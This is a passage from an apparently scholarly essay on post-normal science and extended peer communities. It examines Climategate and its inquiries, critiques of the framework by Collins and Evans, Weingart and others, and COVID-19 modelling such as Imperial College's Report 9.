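The person who announced the release on The Air Vent, a sceptic blog, called it a "random selection". This is hard to believe, because Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) calculated in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* that the released files were less than 0.3 per cent of those on CRU's back-up server, and many were about the unit's most controversial work.

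In the most quoted e-mail, from 1999, Jones described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in a set of tree-ring measurements, which had followed thermometer readings fairly well until about 1960 and then fell while the thermometers showed warming. In a graph for a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones cut off the tree-ring curve where it began to diverge and joined thermometer readings to the end, so that the line kept rising. Many readers of the e-mail mistakenly thought that he was hiding a fall in global temperature.

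The Commons committee accepted that "trick" was a colloquial word for a technique, and found no systematic attempt to mislead. Russell and colleagues called the graph misleading. They thought cutting and joining curves could be legitimate, but that Jones should have told readers about it. They also found that CRU's papers discussed the divergence openly, so specialists could learn about it even though readers of the graph could not.

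The missing part of the curve was important evidence about the quality of the rest. If these trees failed to register the warming after 1960, they might also have missed a warm period in the Middle Ages. In pedigree-matrix terms, Jones had removed a poor validation result from the graph.

Two other e-mails became famous. In one from 2004, Jones wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, even if they had to "redefine" the peer-reviewed literature. The finished report discussed both papers. In the other, from 2009, Kevin Trenberth, an American climate scientist, called it a "travesty" that scientists could not account for the recent lack of warming. He was complaining that instruments could not track where heat was going from year to year, and had said the same in a published paper.

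### Three inquiries

The Commons committee received 58 written submissions and held one oral evidence session before the 2010 general election. The university set up the other two main British inquiries. Lord Oxburgh, a geologist, led a panel that read eleven CRU publications, and Sir Muir Russell, a former university vice-chancellor, led the review of the scientists' conduct. All three inquiries largely cleared the scientists of dishonesty, but two strongly criticised the unit's secrecy.

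| Inquiry | Subject | Honesty | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee, March 2010 | Data sharing, and agreement with other temperature records | No systematic attempt to mislead | A culture of resisting disclosure, with the university's support |
| Oxburgh panel, April 2010 | Published research | No deliberate malpractice | Not a main subject, though the researchers were slightly disorganised |
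| Russell review, July 2010 | Conduct of the scientists | No doubt about their rigour and honesty | A consistent failure to be open enough |

Honesty and openness overlap more than the table suggests. Russell and colleagues found evidence that somebody might have deleted e-mails to keep them from future requests, and counted this as a failure of openness. Deleting them for that reason would not have changed a temperature record, but most people would call it dishonest. The Deputy Information Commissioner indicated that there might have been a breach of the law, but it was too late to prosecute.

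Critics also attacked the inquiries. Montford, in *Climategate Inquiries*, objected that CRU had been able to suggest the papers for the Oxburgh panel to read. This is a reasonable objection to treating the panel's verdict as clearing all the unit's work. Russell's team took about 100 written submissions, but its main interviews were with CRU and university staff. It interviewed none of the bloggers, explaining that it was making findings only about the scientists. Even so, McIntyre knew the disputes over data better than most people and could have pointed out weak answers.

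Neither the committee nor Russell's team set out to judge climate science as a whole, so anyone who wanted to know whether the temperature record was right needed another source.

### Ravetz on Watts Up With That

On 1 December 2009, Ravetz and the climate scientist Mike Hulme argued in a BBC News article that scientists working on subjects like climate change must follow their own norms but also expose their claims to citizens with a legitimate stake in them. They thought the new media made this wider scrutiny possible.

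In February 2010 Ravetz presented the argument to the critics in a guest essay for Watts Up With That, a popular sceptic blog run by Anthony Watts, a former television weather presenter. Straight Shooters' *Climategate* (2010) reposted passages in which Ravetz criticised an "evangelical science" of global warming. Ravetz developed the argument in a 2011 article in the journal *Futures*, "'Climategate' and the maturing of post-normal science". According to the abstract in NUSAP's *Special Issue on Post Normal Science, Futures, March 2011*, he mainly claimed that the scientists had been doing normal science and had not coped with the uncertainties, and that the extended peer community "had come into power" on the critical blogs.

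The following year Ravetz was even more definite, saying that he and Funtowicz could not have known how their idea would be realised, but "Now we know: it is the blogosphere" (quoted in Curry 2012, *Special issue on postnormal climate science*). Judith Curry, an American climate scientist whose blog was popular with sceptics, liked the idea of an extended peer community and told her readers that they belonged to one.

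The sceptics were much less welcoming. Curry recalls that Ravetz "got hammered" at Watts Up With That. Delingpole (2010), in *'Post-normal science' is perfect for climate demagogues*, denied that post-normal science was science. A column that Straight Shooters (2010) reposted accused the Royal Society of listening to "post-normal scientists" who preferred activism to truth, and called Ravetz the "arch-fiend". Some readers objected more carefully. In the comments on Climate Etc.'s *Lisbon Workshop on Reconciliation. Part VII* (2011), a reader trained in the philosophy of science pointed out that scientists argue about uncertain things all the time and do not need a new concept of truth to do so.

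Little evidence supports the accusation that post-normal science had corrupted the field. Jones refused requests because he wanted to protect his work from hostile critics, and he said that other climate scientists didn't routinely publish their code either. People can behave this way without any philosophical justification, and Funtowicz and Ravetz's philosophy recommends the opposite. Ravetz replied that he and his critics were on the same side, since both cared about the integrity of science. He also took some of the criticism seriously and began to distinguish post-normal situations from post-normal practice. Scientists can face a post-normal situation without choosing it, and may then respond well or badly.

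Climate scientists mostly replied to the bloggers, not to Ravetz. A contributor to RealClimate (2011) had asked for the code behind a study linking the sun to the climate and been refused. The contributor thought that accusers who wanted to be taken seriously should meet the standard they demanded of CRU, which is a fair condition for membership of a peer community. Russell and colleagues similarly complained that much of the challenge to CRU did not follow the usual method of testing a conclusion or publishing an alternative.

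### The Lisbon workshop

In January 2011 Ravetz and Ângela Guimarães Pereira, a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, held a workshop in Lisbon on reconciliation. Curry's *Lisbon Workshop on Reconciliation* (2011) lists McIntyre, the economist Ross McKitrick and other critics among the participants, along with Hans von Storch, Jeroen van der Sluijs and two journalists.

The participants got on well, but most of them did not hold extreme views. The organisers brought in an expert on non-violent communication, who was unpopular, partly because the discussion was already fairly civil. The participants did not try to settle any specific scientific dispute, and Curry and others opposed issuing a joint statement. One scientist wanted a select group of sceptics to negotiate with, but the sceptics replied that they had no organisation and often disagreed with each other.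 Any extended peer community that forms by itself has this difficulty, because no member can accept an answer to criticism on behalf of the rest.

Some prominent climate scientists declined to attend. The best-known refusal came from Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate modeller who wrote for RealClimate. *New Scientist* reported that he had declined because he considered the science settled. Schmidt denied this and published his reply to the organisers, in which he said that the real conflict was over what to do about emissions, but the invitation excluded discussion of policy. He thought the supposed scientific conflicts were mostly substitutes for political ones, and saw no way to reconcile researchers with people who were looking for evidence to support a position they already held.

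Schmidt's diagnosis resembled Funtowicz and Ravetz's own account of how interested parties start disputes over method. If interested parties were doing so here, a workshop that left out policy was unlikely to end the dispute.

### What the critics got right

Outside critics found real errors. In 2007 McIntyre noticed a suspicious jump in NASA's US temperature record around 2000, where the agency had joined two versions of the data. NASA lowered its recent US figures by about 0.15 °C, but the effect on the global average was negligible.

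McIntyre and McKitrick also attacked the statistics behind the "hockey stick", a graph by Michael Mann and colleagues in which temperatures stay fairly level for centuries and then rise sharply. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council agreed that Mann's method could bias the shape of the curve, but thought this had little effect on the result. The panel was confident that recent decades were the warmest for 400 years, and less confident about earlier centuries. The critics had helped to show that the uncertainty was larger than many people had assumed, but not that the warming was unremarkable.

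John Graham-Cumming, a professional programmer, read the released computer code and told the Commons committee that it had obvious bugs and poor documentation. Jones replied that this code came from a different project. Graham-Cumming then found a bug in how the temperature record's own code calculated error ranges. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, confirmed the mistake, which did not affect the warming trend. A climate scientist reviewing the record might not have looked for such a bug, so this is good evidence that people from other professions can contribute to a review.

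A blogger could sometimes contribute to research more directly. *Learning the lessons of Climategate* (Raman and Pearce, 2020) cites an ethnographic study of tree-ring researchers in which one respected scientist came to regard the blogger Montford as a "civil" sceptic. The study concluded that their exchange improved the science.

### What they got wrong

The critics' larger claims held up much less well. In early 2010 Watts and others alleged that American officials had removed weather stations from cold places to exaggerate warming. A reader of Die Klimazwiebel (2010) cited this allegation as an example of the nonsense that people can spread on blogs with impunity.

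Dropping cold stations, as alleged, would not by itself create a warming trend, because CRU first converts each reading into an anomaly, the difference from that station's own average for 1961–90. Suppose one station averages 5 °C and another 15 °C. Dropping the cold station raises the average temperature from 10 °C to 15 °C, but if neither place has warmed, both anomalies are zero and their average stays at zero. Removing stations could still distort the result if the missing places had warmed more slowly than the others, but volunteers who compared the dropped and retained stations found similar trends.

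Watts had a better case on the siting of weather stations. His volunteers photographed hundreds of American stations and found many next to car parks, buildings and air-conditioning units. The photographs were useful "extended facts" that the official network should have collected itself. But in 2011 a study Watts co-wrote found that poor siting exaggerated the warming of night-time lows and understated the warming of daytime highs, and that the two errors nearly cancelled out in the average.

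In July 2012 Watts released a manuscript claiming that poorly sited weather stations had greatly inflated measured American warming after all. Variable Variability's *The 10th anniversary of the still unpublished Watts et al. (2012) manuscript* (2022) calls it deeply flawed.

### Recalculating the temperature record

To check whether CRU had manipulated its record, Russell's team made its own, using station data from public sources and a program it wrote itself. Gavin and Mike, writing on RealClimate, point out that this took two days. The team found much the same warming as CRU with different selections of stations, and with both adjusted and unadjusted data. In October 2010 the Independent Climate Change Email Review (2010) published the code so that anyone could run it.

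Volunteers did similar work. In the Clear Climate Code project, British programmers rewrote NASA's temperature software in a more readable language. They found some minor bugs, but the results hardly changed. Several bloggers made their own global temperature records from the raw data. One of them, Jeff Condon, ran The Air Vent, the blog where the link to the stolen e-mails had appeared. He and another sceptic produced a record that showed at least as much warming as CRU's.

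The largest recalculation was Berkeley Earth, a project led by the American physicist Richard Muller. He had publicly criticised the hockey stick and Jones's graph, and some of his funding came from a foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist who also funded opponents of climate policy. The team combined data from more than 39,000 stations, several times as many as CRU used. It also kept short and broken records that other groups discarded, and split a record wherever a station seemed to have moved or changed its instruments.

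In March 2011 Watts promised to accept Berkeley Earth's result, even if it proved him wrong. In October the team reported that land temperatures had risen by about 0.9 °C since the 1950s, closely matching existing records, and that neither urban heating nor poorly placed weather stations explained the rise. Watts then objected to the team's methods and to its publicizing the results before peer review.

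Muller wrote in *The New York Times* in July 2012 that he now thought humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. His evidence for this was weaker than for the warming itself, since it relied mainly on how well carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions fitted the temperature curve. Curry, who had worked with the team, was not persuaded.

These recalculations were not fully independent. Jones told the Commons committee that the groups used much of the same raw data, so a fault in the thermometers could affect all of their results. Their agreement is strong evidence against the main accusation, that CRU created the warming by choosing or adjusting stations. Checking the thermometers themselves required other evidence, such as siting studies or the satellite records that the committee also cited.

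### Data released, conclusions unchanged

The bloggers had much more effect on access to data than on the scientific conclusions. Russell's team recommended that CRU publish enough information with each paper for others to replicate the results. Carbon Brief's *‘Time to move on’* (2011) reported that the unit was hiring staff to put more than 20 years of data in one place. In July 2011, after two academics from other fields won a ruling from the Information Commissioner, CRU released the data from all its stations except 19 in Poland. Russell and colleagues thought that, "like it or not", blogs had changed how scientists would have to work.

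This supports part of Ravetz's claim, since the bloggers did have power and used it to get data that ordinary referees had seldom asked for. It does not support the view in his 2012 essay, quoted by Curry, that climate science "seems to be going down with a whimper". When CRU and the Met Office revised their global record in 2012, the new version showed slightly more warming since 1998 than the old one, mainly because they had added stations in the fast-warming Arctic.

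The bloggers were also an odd example of post-normal science. *Mapping the climate sceptical blogosphere* (2015) identifies 171 sceptic blogs and finds that the three most central, which included Climate Audit and Watts Up With That, concentrated on the science and the conduct of scientists. The bloggers were mostly doing what referees do, though they had more time and were less polite. They argued most about the temperature record, which a competent team could check in two days, so normal science could answer their main question.

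## Relativism and denialism objections, 1997–2017

Ravetz called the climate bloggers of 2009–2010 an extended peer community, but he and Funtowicz had no test for telling a blogger who found a real bug from one who alleged fraud without checking. Academic critics had worried about gaps like this since the late 1990s. Some thought post-normal science was an old idea with a new name. Others feared it would leave nobody entitled to say that one side of a scientific dispute was wrong, or would help companies with an interest in prolonging such disputes.

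### An old debate with a new name

Peter Weingart, a German sociologist of science, argued in 1997 that post-normal science had no new theory of knowledge and mostly repeated a 1970s debate about the "finalization thesis". This thesis held that once a field has a mature basic theory, society's practical goals can steer its further research. Academics had already argued over whether such steering changes only the topics scientists study or also the knowledge they produce.

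Weingart (2019), in *How Robust Is "Socially Robust Knowledge"?*, made a similar complaint about a related idea. Helga Nowotny, Peter Scott and Michael Gibbons had proposed that science would produce "socially robust" knowledge if it opened itself to society's concerns. Weingart looked for a definition in their book and found only hints. He thought the real difficulty was an old one, that elected governments get their authority from votes, scientists get theirs from certified knowledge, and neither can replace the other. He argued that vague terms are popular because they create the illusion that somebody has solved this problem, and that if the terms were more concrete, "the message would be more disappointing".

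This counts against the grander claims for post-normal science. Funtowicz and Ravetz announced a new type of science for a new epoch, and *An Epoch-Making Change* criticises similar claims by Nowotny's group. But an old idea can still be right, and Funtowicz and Ravetz also made proposals specific enough to be proved wrong. An analyst can show that a pedigree score is wrong, and researchers can check whether outsiders find errors that referees miss.

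Weingart's complaint fits some of their followers better. Kønig, Børsen and Emmeche (2017), in *The Ethos of Post-Normal Science*, collected 397 documents that aimed to improve scientific advice along post-normal lines, and found 33 norms and values in them, from sustainability and quality to dignity and trust. They condensed these into the acronym TRUST, for transparency, robustness, uncertainty management, sustainability and transdisciplinarity. The last letter originally stood for tolerance, but they thought "transdisciplinarity" would appeal more broadly. A list like this is little help to someone deciding whether to accept a disputed study.

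### Where the extension stops

Two sociologists at Cardiff University, Collins and Evans, raised a more damaging objection in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They accepted that people without scientific credentials sometimes have knowledge that scientists need, but worried that sociologists had argued for widening participation in technical decisions without saying where to stop. They called this the "Problem of Extension". If nothing distinguishes experts from other people, there are no grounds for excluding anyone, and the word "expert" becomes meaningless.

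Collins had helped to create the problem with his early research, which presented science as a craft embedded in society. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he recalls that this work became swamped in a postmodernism with an "antiscience flavor". He and Evans did not want to return to the 1950s, when scientific training seemed to qualify a person to speak with authority on almost anything. They proposed that people with relevant experience should contribute to technical judgments, whether or not they have formal qualifications.

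Collins and Evans used the Cumbrian sheep farmers to illustrate the difference between experience and stake. They imagined that London financiers had bought the farms just before the Chernobyl accident and kept the farmers on as managers. As owners of the sheep, the financiers would have had the most to lose, but they would have known nothing about how sheep behave on the fells. Collins and Evans would have given the financiers a say in what the government should do, and the farmers a place among the specialists working out what was happening to the sheep.

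The same rule excludes most scientists. Collins and Evans used the term "core-set" for the people who do experiments or theoretical work directly relevant to a dispute, often only about a dozen. A scientist from another field has no more standing in that dispute than any other citizen.

Sometimes the rule calls for less public involvement. In July 1984, Britain's electricity generating board crashed a train into a flask of the type used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone who still wasn't convinced never would be. But the board had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon, and there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Other experts pointed out that the wheels could have dug into the ground and worsened the impact, and that a rail might have pierced the flask. Viewers could hardly have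 known this. Collins and Evans thought that a smaller group of experts, including some from environmental organisations, would have judged the test better.

Collins and Evans agreed with Funtowicz and Ravetz that science alone cannot settle some issues, but said that post-normal science treats different kinds of expertise as interchangeable and has no clear criteria for including or excluding anyone. They proposed that experts of all kinds work on the technical question while citizens and stakeholders decide what to do in the meantime.

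Funtowicz and Ravetz have a partial reply. They never said that every opinion on a technical question is equally good, and they left specialists in charge of their accepted spheres of work. The two processes are also harder to separate than Collins and Evans suggest. In the Dutch power-line case, the government's question contained the most important assumption, and experts who answered only the technical part would have left it unchallenged.

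Experience is not a complete rule either, since an astrologer may have decades of it. Collins and Evans excluded astrology because its practitioners' expertise is not continuous with that of the scientists in the core-set, but they admitted they had almost nothing to say about how to choose between fields. They finally appealed to a preference for a society in which specialists judge specialist questions ("this is the kind of society we like"). I share that preference, but it will not persuade people who don't, such as astrologers.

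The original definition is still flawed despite these gaps. Funtowicz and Ravetz admit people to the extended peer community because they have a stake, but the example of the financiers shows that having a stake does not make someone a competent judge of evidence.

### Whether every party gets its own facts

Collins and Evans also argued against relativism, the view that the truth of a claim depends on the standpoint of the people who hold it. They asked whether academics who think science is entirely political can still say that the tobacco industry misrepresented the epidemiology of smoking. On a relativist view, the industry was only expressing its own outlook, so its opponents could fight it politically but could not say that it had got the science wrong.

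They directed this argument at theories that would have separate sciences for different social groups, and it is a strong argument against those theories. It would also apply to post-normal science if "quality" meant whatever suits each party, but parties can share the same facts and still need different degrees of confidence in a claim, as in Woburn.

Some post-normal writing blurs the distinction between acceptability and accuracy. Kønig and colleagues report that a policy is "socially robust" if it is compatible with the values of many stakeholders, which is a reasonable aim for a policy. They also say that the information behind it should be socially robust, which is much less clear, because wider acceptance does not make a measurement more accurate.

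### Scientists as advocates

In a 2011 article, the political scientist Jörg Friedrichs compared climate research with research on "peak energy", the expectation that production of oil and other fuels will soon reach a maximum and decline. He argued that climate scientists had extended their peer community and in the process become "stealth advocates", who promote a policy while claiming only to report the science. Energy researchers had not extended theirs and still had a reputation for neutrality.

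If Friedrichs is right, extending the peer community destroys what makes scientific advice worth having. Collins and Evans cite surveys that give this worry some support. In a British poll in March 2001, 65 per cent of respondents said they would generally trust scientists to tell the truth, but other surveys found much less trust in scientists who worked for government or industry.

But comparing two fields cannot show that extension was the cause. Climate research had a large intergovernmental panel, and its findings threatened some very rich industries. These conditions would have drawn its scientists into politics whoever reviewed their papers. The extension was also mostly to governments and other experts, not to the public. Post-normal writers also advise against stealth. Kønig and colleagues list transparency among their central values, and want advisers to disclose conflicts of interest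 and assumptions that depend on values. A scientist who follows this advice may still be an advocate, but does so openly.

### Unequal seats at the table

Also in 2011, Anna Wesselink and Robert Hoppe, who study how governments use science, argued that post-normal science has a theory of knowledge but neglects politics and power. A company can send lawyers and toxicologists to a meeting that residents have to attend after work. Whoever organises the meeting chooses the question and the guests, and can ignore the result. Such a meeting may only make a decision look more democratic.

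Collins and Evans took two examples of people staying away from conferences on disputed technologies from the work of Arie Rip, a Dutch specialist in technology assessment. In the United States, opponents of the weedkiller 2,4,5-T refused to attend a second conference on the dispute because they felt that the first had co-opted them. In the Netherlands and Austria, supporters of nuclear power so dominated conferences on energy that the public they wanted to persuade stayed away.

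Funtowicz and Ravetz acknowledged the inequality in 1993, writing that extended peer communities usually had no steady funding and little training, and were divided by class, ethnicity, gender and education. But they called the resulting confusion "inevitable, and indeed healthy", a view that is easier to hold for a side that has lawyers. Their one practical example was American support for "intervenors", outside parties who take part in some official decisions.

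Later researchers accepted the criticism. Kovacic and Biggeri describe a 2022 article by Strumińska-Kutra and Scholl, who found that post-normal science still lacked good ways to detect and deal with power. They added that researchers who organise a participatory study have power of their own, which should be scrutinised.

Residents often suspect that officials will reinterpret a study's results to suit a policy they have already chosen. To address this, researchers studying pollution and disease in the Serchio valley in Tuscany had residents and local institutions discuss, before the study ended, what each possible result would mean and what should follow from it. This is a good idea, because at that stage nobody knows which reading will favour them. However, the account comes from people who ran the study, and it does not establish that the officials kept to what they had discussed. The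 objection shows that inviting outsiders is not enough, without showing that they are bad judges of evidence.

### Organised doubt

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how a few well-connected American scientists helped industries resist regulation for decades. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, advised a tobacco company on its research funding and later disputed the evidence for global warming. Fred Singer, whose climate book Hulme had reviewed generously, also disputed the dangers of second-hand smoke. They could delay regulation without winning the argument, because governments often put off acting when they think the science is unsettled.

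Post-normal science seems especially vulnerable to companies that manufacture controversy. It applies where facts are uncertain and values in dispute, and a company can pay people to dispute almost anything. Funtowicz and Ravetz recommend including everyone with a stake in the dispute, which obviously includes the company, so it could gain a place among those who judge the evidence.

Collins and Evans explain why manufactured doubt is effective. Specialists hear every counter-argument and are slow to become certain, while outsiders usually learn about science from textbooks and news reports that leave out most of the arguments. When outsiders see an unfinished dispute, ordinary disagreement looks to them like ignorance or incompetence. To create doubt, a campaigner only has to show people how scientists normally argue and suggest that something has gone wrong.

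Kovacic and Biggeri reply that post-normal science "is not the science of post-truth", and that people can misuse its insights by exaggerating uncertainty or by playing it down. This is true but a weak defence, since a framework for disputed science should be designed with misuse in mind. A better reply is that analysts can use its tools to check the pedigree of a doubt as well as of a number, by asking who raised it, what data support it, and whether anyone has tested it. Oreskes and Conway could also document the tobacco campaign partly because leaks and lawsuits had exposed the companies' internal papers. These papers were "extended facts" in Funtowicz and Ravetz's sense, and the people who made them public were mostly lawyers, journalists and whistleblowers, not referees.

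Funtowicz and Ravetz saw part of the danger. They wrote that some participants in environmental disputes treat scientists as hired guns who should supply helpful data and suppress the rest, while others reject any evidence against their case. They asked whether such people are legitimate members of an extended peer community, but did not say yes or no. They observed that traditional science had always included such people, and that an implicit "ethical commitment to integrity" had let the community as a whole maintain its quality.

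Traditional science did a lot to support that commitment to integrity. A stubborn chemist still needs referees to accept papers, colleagues to share equipment and a committee to renew a grant. A lobbyist needs none of these and may get a bonus for refusing to concede. Funtowicz and Ravetz were relying on people to act with integrity when they had no shared training and no way to penalise each other.

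### Complementary medicine as a type-case

Funtowicz and Ravetz thought post-normal science might develop more smoothly in health than in environmental policy, because individual patients can act on their preferences, so they suggested complementary medicine as a "type-case". It is a poor example and exposes a weakness in the argument that users can judge the quality of a product.

Unlike a farmer who has bought a pesticide, a patient who takes a remedy and recovers cannot see what would have happened without it. Most colds and many backaches get better anyway, so a useless treatment can have thousands of satisfied users. Trials have comparison groups for this reason, and an ordinary trial can usually show whether a remedy does better than a placebo. Patients can help decide what a trial is for, but their enthusiasm for a remedy cannot replace the trial's result.

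Homeopathy, in which practitioners often dilute a substance until none of it is likely to remain, is also a difficult case for Collins and Evans. When the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste claimed that such solutions still had biological effects, scientists brought in a stage magician to help investigate. Collins and Evans were unsure whether this was a way to dismiss an unwelcome claim without doing the laboratory work or a sensible use of someone who knows how people get fooled. But homeopaths have long experience too. Anyone who admits the magician and excludes the homeopaths has already judged which experience is relevant, and that judgment is a large part of the dispute.

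### Four entry rules and one awkward critic

An extended peer community could admit people for their stake, their relevant experience, their conduct in argument, or their willingness to state what would change their minds. To see how these rules differ, suppose a study of factory workers exposed to a solvent finds 30 cancers where 20 would be normal, a relative risk of 1.5. An epidemiologist paid by the solvent's manufacturer notices that the researchers counted six patients twice, so the correct figure is 24 cancers and the relative risk is 1.2. The epidemiologist also says that the solvent is harmless, which does not follow.

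If a stake in the outcome qualifies someone for the extended peer community, the manufacturer's epidemiologist qualifies because the company has a great deal to lose. Its lawyers and publicists also qualify, though they may know nothing about cancer. A retired statistician abroad who noticed the same six patients would have no obvious stake and might be excluded. This rule gives no reason to accept the critic's correction and reject the claim that the solvent is harmless.

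Requiring relevant experience would again admit the epidemiologist, this time for a better reason, and would exclude the publicists. But a student with no experience could also have spotted the duplicates, and an experienced critic may be better than most people at hiding an inconvenient result.

Robert Merton, an American sociologist, included "disinterestedness" among the norms of science. A strict reading would exclude anyone paid by the manufacturer, and the study's error would go uncorrected. Kønig and colleagues would have the critic disclose the payment instead. They recognise that disinterestedness can conflict with post-normal values like accountability, and offer their list as a basis for negotiation rather than a membership test. A usable rule might require critics to disclose who pays them, share their calculations, answer replies and correct their own mistakes. If this critic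 hid the payment, other people would have good reason to distrust any later claim they could not check, but the six patients would still be duplicates.

The remaining rule, that critics state what evidence would change their minds, resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's demand that a scientific claim be open to refutation. An abstract on Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* suggests keeping Popper's criterion and Merton's norms as aspirations, even though sociologists no longer think they describe how science works. The critic might agree that the solvent is dangerous if a larger study finds a relative risk above 1.3. Such a commitment would help distinguish a sceptic from someone who will never concede. But a critic could ask for a trial that deliberately exposes workers to the solvent, which no ethics committee would allow. People can also break their word, as Anthony Watts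 did over Berkeley Earth's temperature record. The test should cover only factual claims, so a resident who thinks that no company may expose people to a chemical without asking them need not name a relative risk that would change their mind.

All four rules fail when people use them to decide whether to examine the critic's point. People can recount the patients without trusting the epidemiologist. Anyone should be able to report a specific error that others can check, along with an estimate of how much it changes the result. Asking for the estimate also helps protect a small team from a flood of trivial complaints. Rip came close to this when he wrote that participation "has to be earned on the basis of specific claims".

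A seat on the panel is different, because panel members make judgments that others must take partly on trust, such as how much weight a weak study deserves. It is reasonable to require experience and good conduct for that role, and a stated test is a useful addition. Having a stake in the outcome should count when people decide what the study is for and which error would be worse. Under these rules, the manufacturer's epidemiologist gets the correction made and may get a seat after disclosing the payment, but the claim that the solvent is harmless gets no extra credence.

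Funtowicz and Ravetz's definition of the extended peer community treats having a stake in an issue as enough to make someone a judge of the evidence. Organised doubt and the problem of extension together show that a stake is not enough. The argument about power shows that the model also needs a way to fund weaker parties' participation and bind the organisers to the outcome, which Funtowicz and Ravetz did not supply. Weingart was right that the idea is less new than its name, and Friedrichs was right that advisers can become campaigners, but neither point shows that specialists check evidence better when nobody else is allowed to examine it.

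## Post-normal readings of the COVID-19 pandemic, 2020–2023

In late March 2020, with much of Europe in lockdown, Waltner-Toews, Funtowicz, Ravetz and six colleagues published the essay "Post-normal pandemics". They argued that the predictions behind the lockdowns looked precise only because modellers had artificially compressed the uncertainty, and that better data could not settle how the sacrifices should be shared. They wanted governments to aim for resilience instead of prediction and control, and to seek policies that would help whichever side of a scientific dispute proved right. They also wanted everyone affected to join an extended peer community, and cited Taiwan as evidence that trust, participation and transparency could work.

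Advocates of extended peer communities did not explain how to consult them in an emergency. Modellers in London were assuming that early infections doubled every five days. At that rate, infections would have grown about sevenfold during two weeks of consultation. Taiwan involved the public in its response, but it also screened travellers and quarantined contacts very early, so it is hard to say what participation contributed.

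The essay also extended the peer community to "the whole world", because everybody's behaviour affected the spread of the virus. Ravetz similarly wrote in *Science for a Proper Recovery* (Issues in Science and Technology) that a great many people had to take an active part in making the restrictions effective and bearable. This is true, but someone who wears a mask is carrying out a policy, not checking the evidence for it as a peer would.

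### Four conditions at once

Funtowicz later listed COVID-19 and sea-level rise as post-normal problems, and a new epidemic fits the formula better than most of his and Ravetz's original examples. Facts were uncertain in March 2020, when nobody knew how many people had the virus, how often people without symptoms passed it on, or how long immunity lasted. Values were in dispute because closing schools, for instance, protected grandparents while placing part of the burden on children. Hundreds of thousands of lives were at stake, as well as jobs and civil liberties. Decisions were urgent because each week of delay multiplied the infections.

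These conditions describe the epidemic as a whole, but not every question within it. Nerlich (2021), in *Public engagement with 'post-normal science'*, noticed that people used the term for the situation and, more often, for a method of handling it, two meanings Ravetz had separated after Climategate. A virologist sequencing the virus, for example, was working in a post-normal situation but did not need a post-normal method.

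### The Imperial College projections

On 16 March 2020 Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London published the most famous projections of the pandemic in *Report 9*. They adapted a simulation written for influenza planning, in which imaginary people live in households, go to school or work, and infect each other. They assumed that each case would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die. If nobody did anything, which they called unlikely, they projected that 81 per cent of people would catch the virus, and that about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

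Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic by isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s apart from others. This might halve the deaths, but critical care demand would still peak at about eight times the surge capacity. Suppression would reverse the epidemic's growth by having the whole population cut its contacts, perhaps for 18 months or more, until a vaccine arrived. The team preferred suppression for countries able to achieve it, but said they had not considered the ethical or economic implications of either strategy.

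Ferguson had already e-mailed an earlier paper to an adviser in 10 Downing Street on 10 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023). The government tightened its advice on 16 March and ordered a lockdown a week later. Medical Brief reported that people involved in the decision said the Imperial study had helped change the government's position. Other teams were also modelling the epidemic, so Imperial's report was an important influence but not the only one.

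The figure of 510,000 was much less certain than it looked. The team gave a 95 per cent range of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent for the fatality rate. If deaths rise in proportion to that rate, the total could range from about 230,000 to 790,000. This uncertainty made the projection a poor forecast of the number of deaths, but it hardly affected the choice between the strategies. Projected demand was eight times capacity, so even if the estimate was three times too high, mitigation would still have overwhelmed the hospitals unless people sharply reduced their contacts without being told to.

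The more serious weakness was the choice of what to model. Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, the second report of Britain's public inquiry, quotes John Edmunds, a modeller on the government's advisory group. Edmunds said the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was not clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. The modellers had let a guess about politics limit what they studied. People outside the group were less inhibited. On 10 March 2020 Tomás Pueyo, an engineer and entrepreneur with no training in epidemiology, published a widely read essay urging immediate social distancing.

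### Testing 940 inputs

Researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań later measured how strongly uncertainty about the inputs affected the results of Imperial's code, CovidSim. The code had 940 input parameters, many of them unused for COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers varied 60 of them and kept the 19 that mattered most. They then ran the code 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios, drawing new values for these 19 inputs each time.

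On average, the standard deviation of an input was about 20 per cent of its mean. For predicted deaths it was 61 per cent in the first scenario and 39 per cent in the second, so the code amplified the uncertainty by a factor of about three in the first and two in the second. Imperial originally predicted 8,700 deaths for the first scenario. The average over all the runs was almost double that, with a small chance of five or six times Imperial's figure.

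Even this wide range did not match what happened, since deaths in Britain rose earlier than in either scenario. The researchers concluded that the epidemic must have started sooner than the Imperial team had assumed. Varying the inputs could not reveal processes missing from the model or show that the scenario was wrong. The test also covered only suppression, so it does not show whether 510,000 deaths was a reasonable estimate for an uncontrolled epidemic.

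Just three inputs explained between half and two-thirds of the variation. One was the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which is biological. The other two, how much social distancing reduced contacts and how long cases took to isolate, depend largely on behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues had assumed, for example, that half of households would comply with a 14-day quarantine. A cleaner without sick pay might have known better than a modeller whether that was realistic, so "extended facts" are useful here, although a quick survey would have been more reliable than a few people's testimony.

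The test required a supercomputer and specialists in computational science. It appeared in February 2021, eleven months after the decision it might have informed.

### A manifesto for modellers

Ravetz was also among the 22 signatories of *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020), a manifesto published in *Nature* in June 2020. It warned modellers about unexamined assumptions, excessive complexity, biased framing, the side effects of quantification and unacknowledged ignorance. Much of this repeats sensitivity auditing. Its best example of excessive complexity was a safety assessment for the proposed Yucca Mountain nuclear waste store in Nevada. The assessment combined 286 sub-models, but one key variable, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

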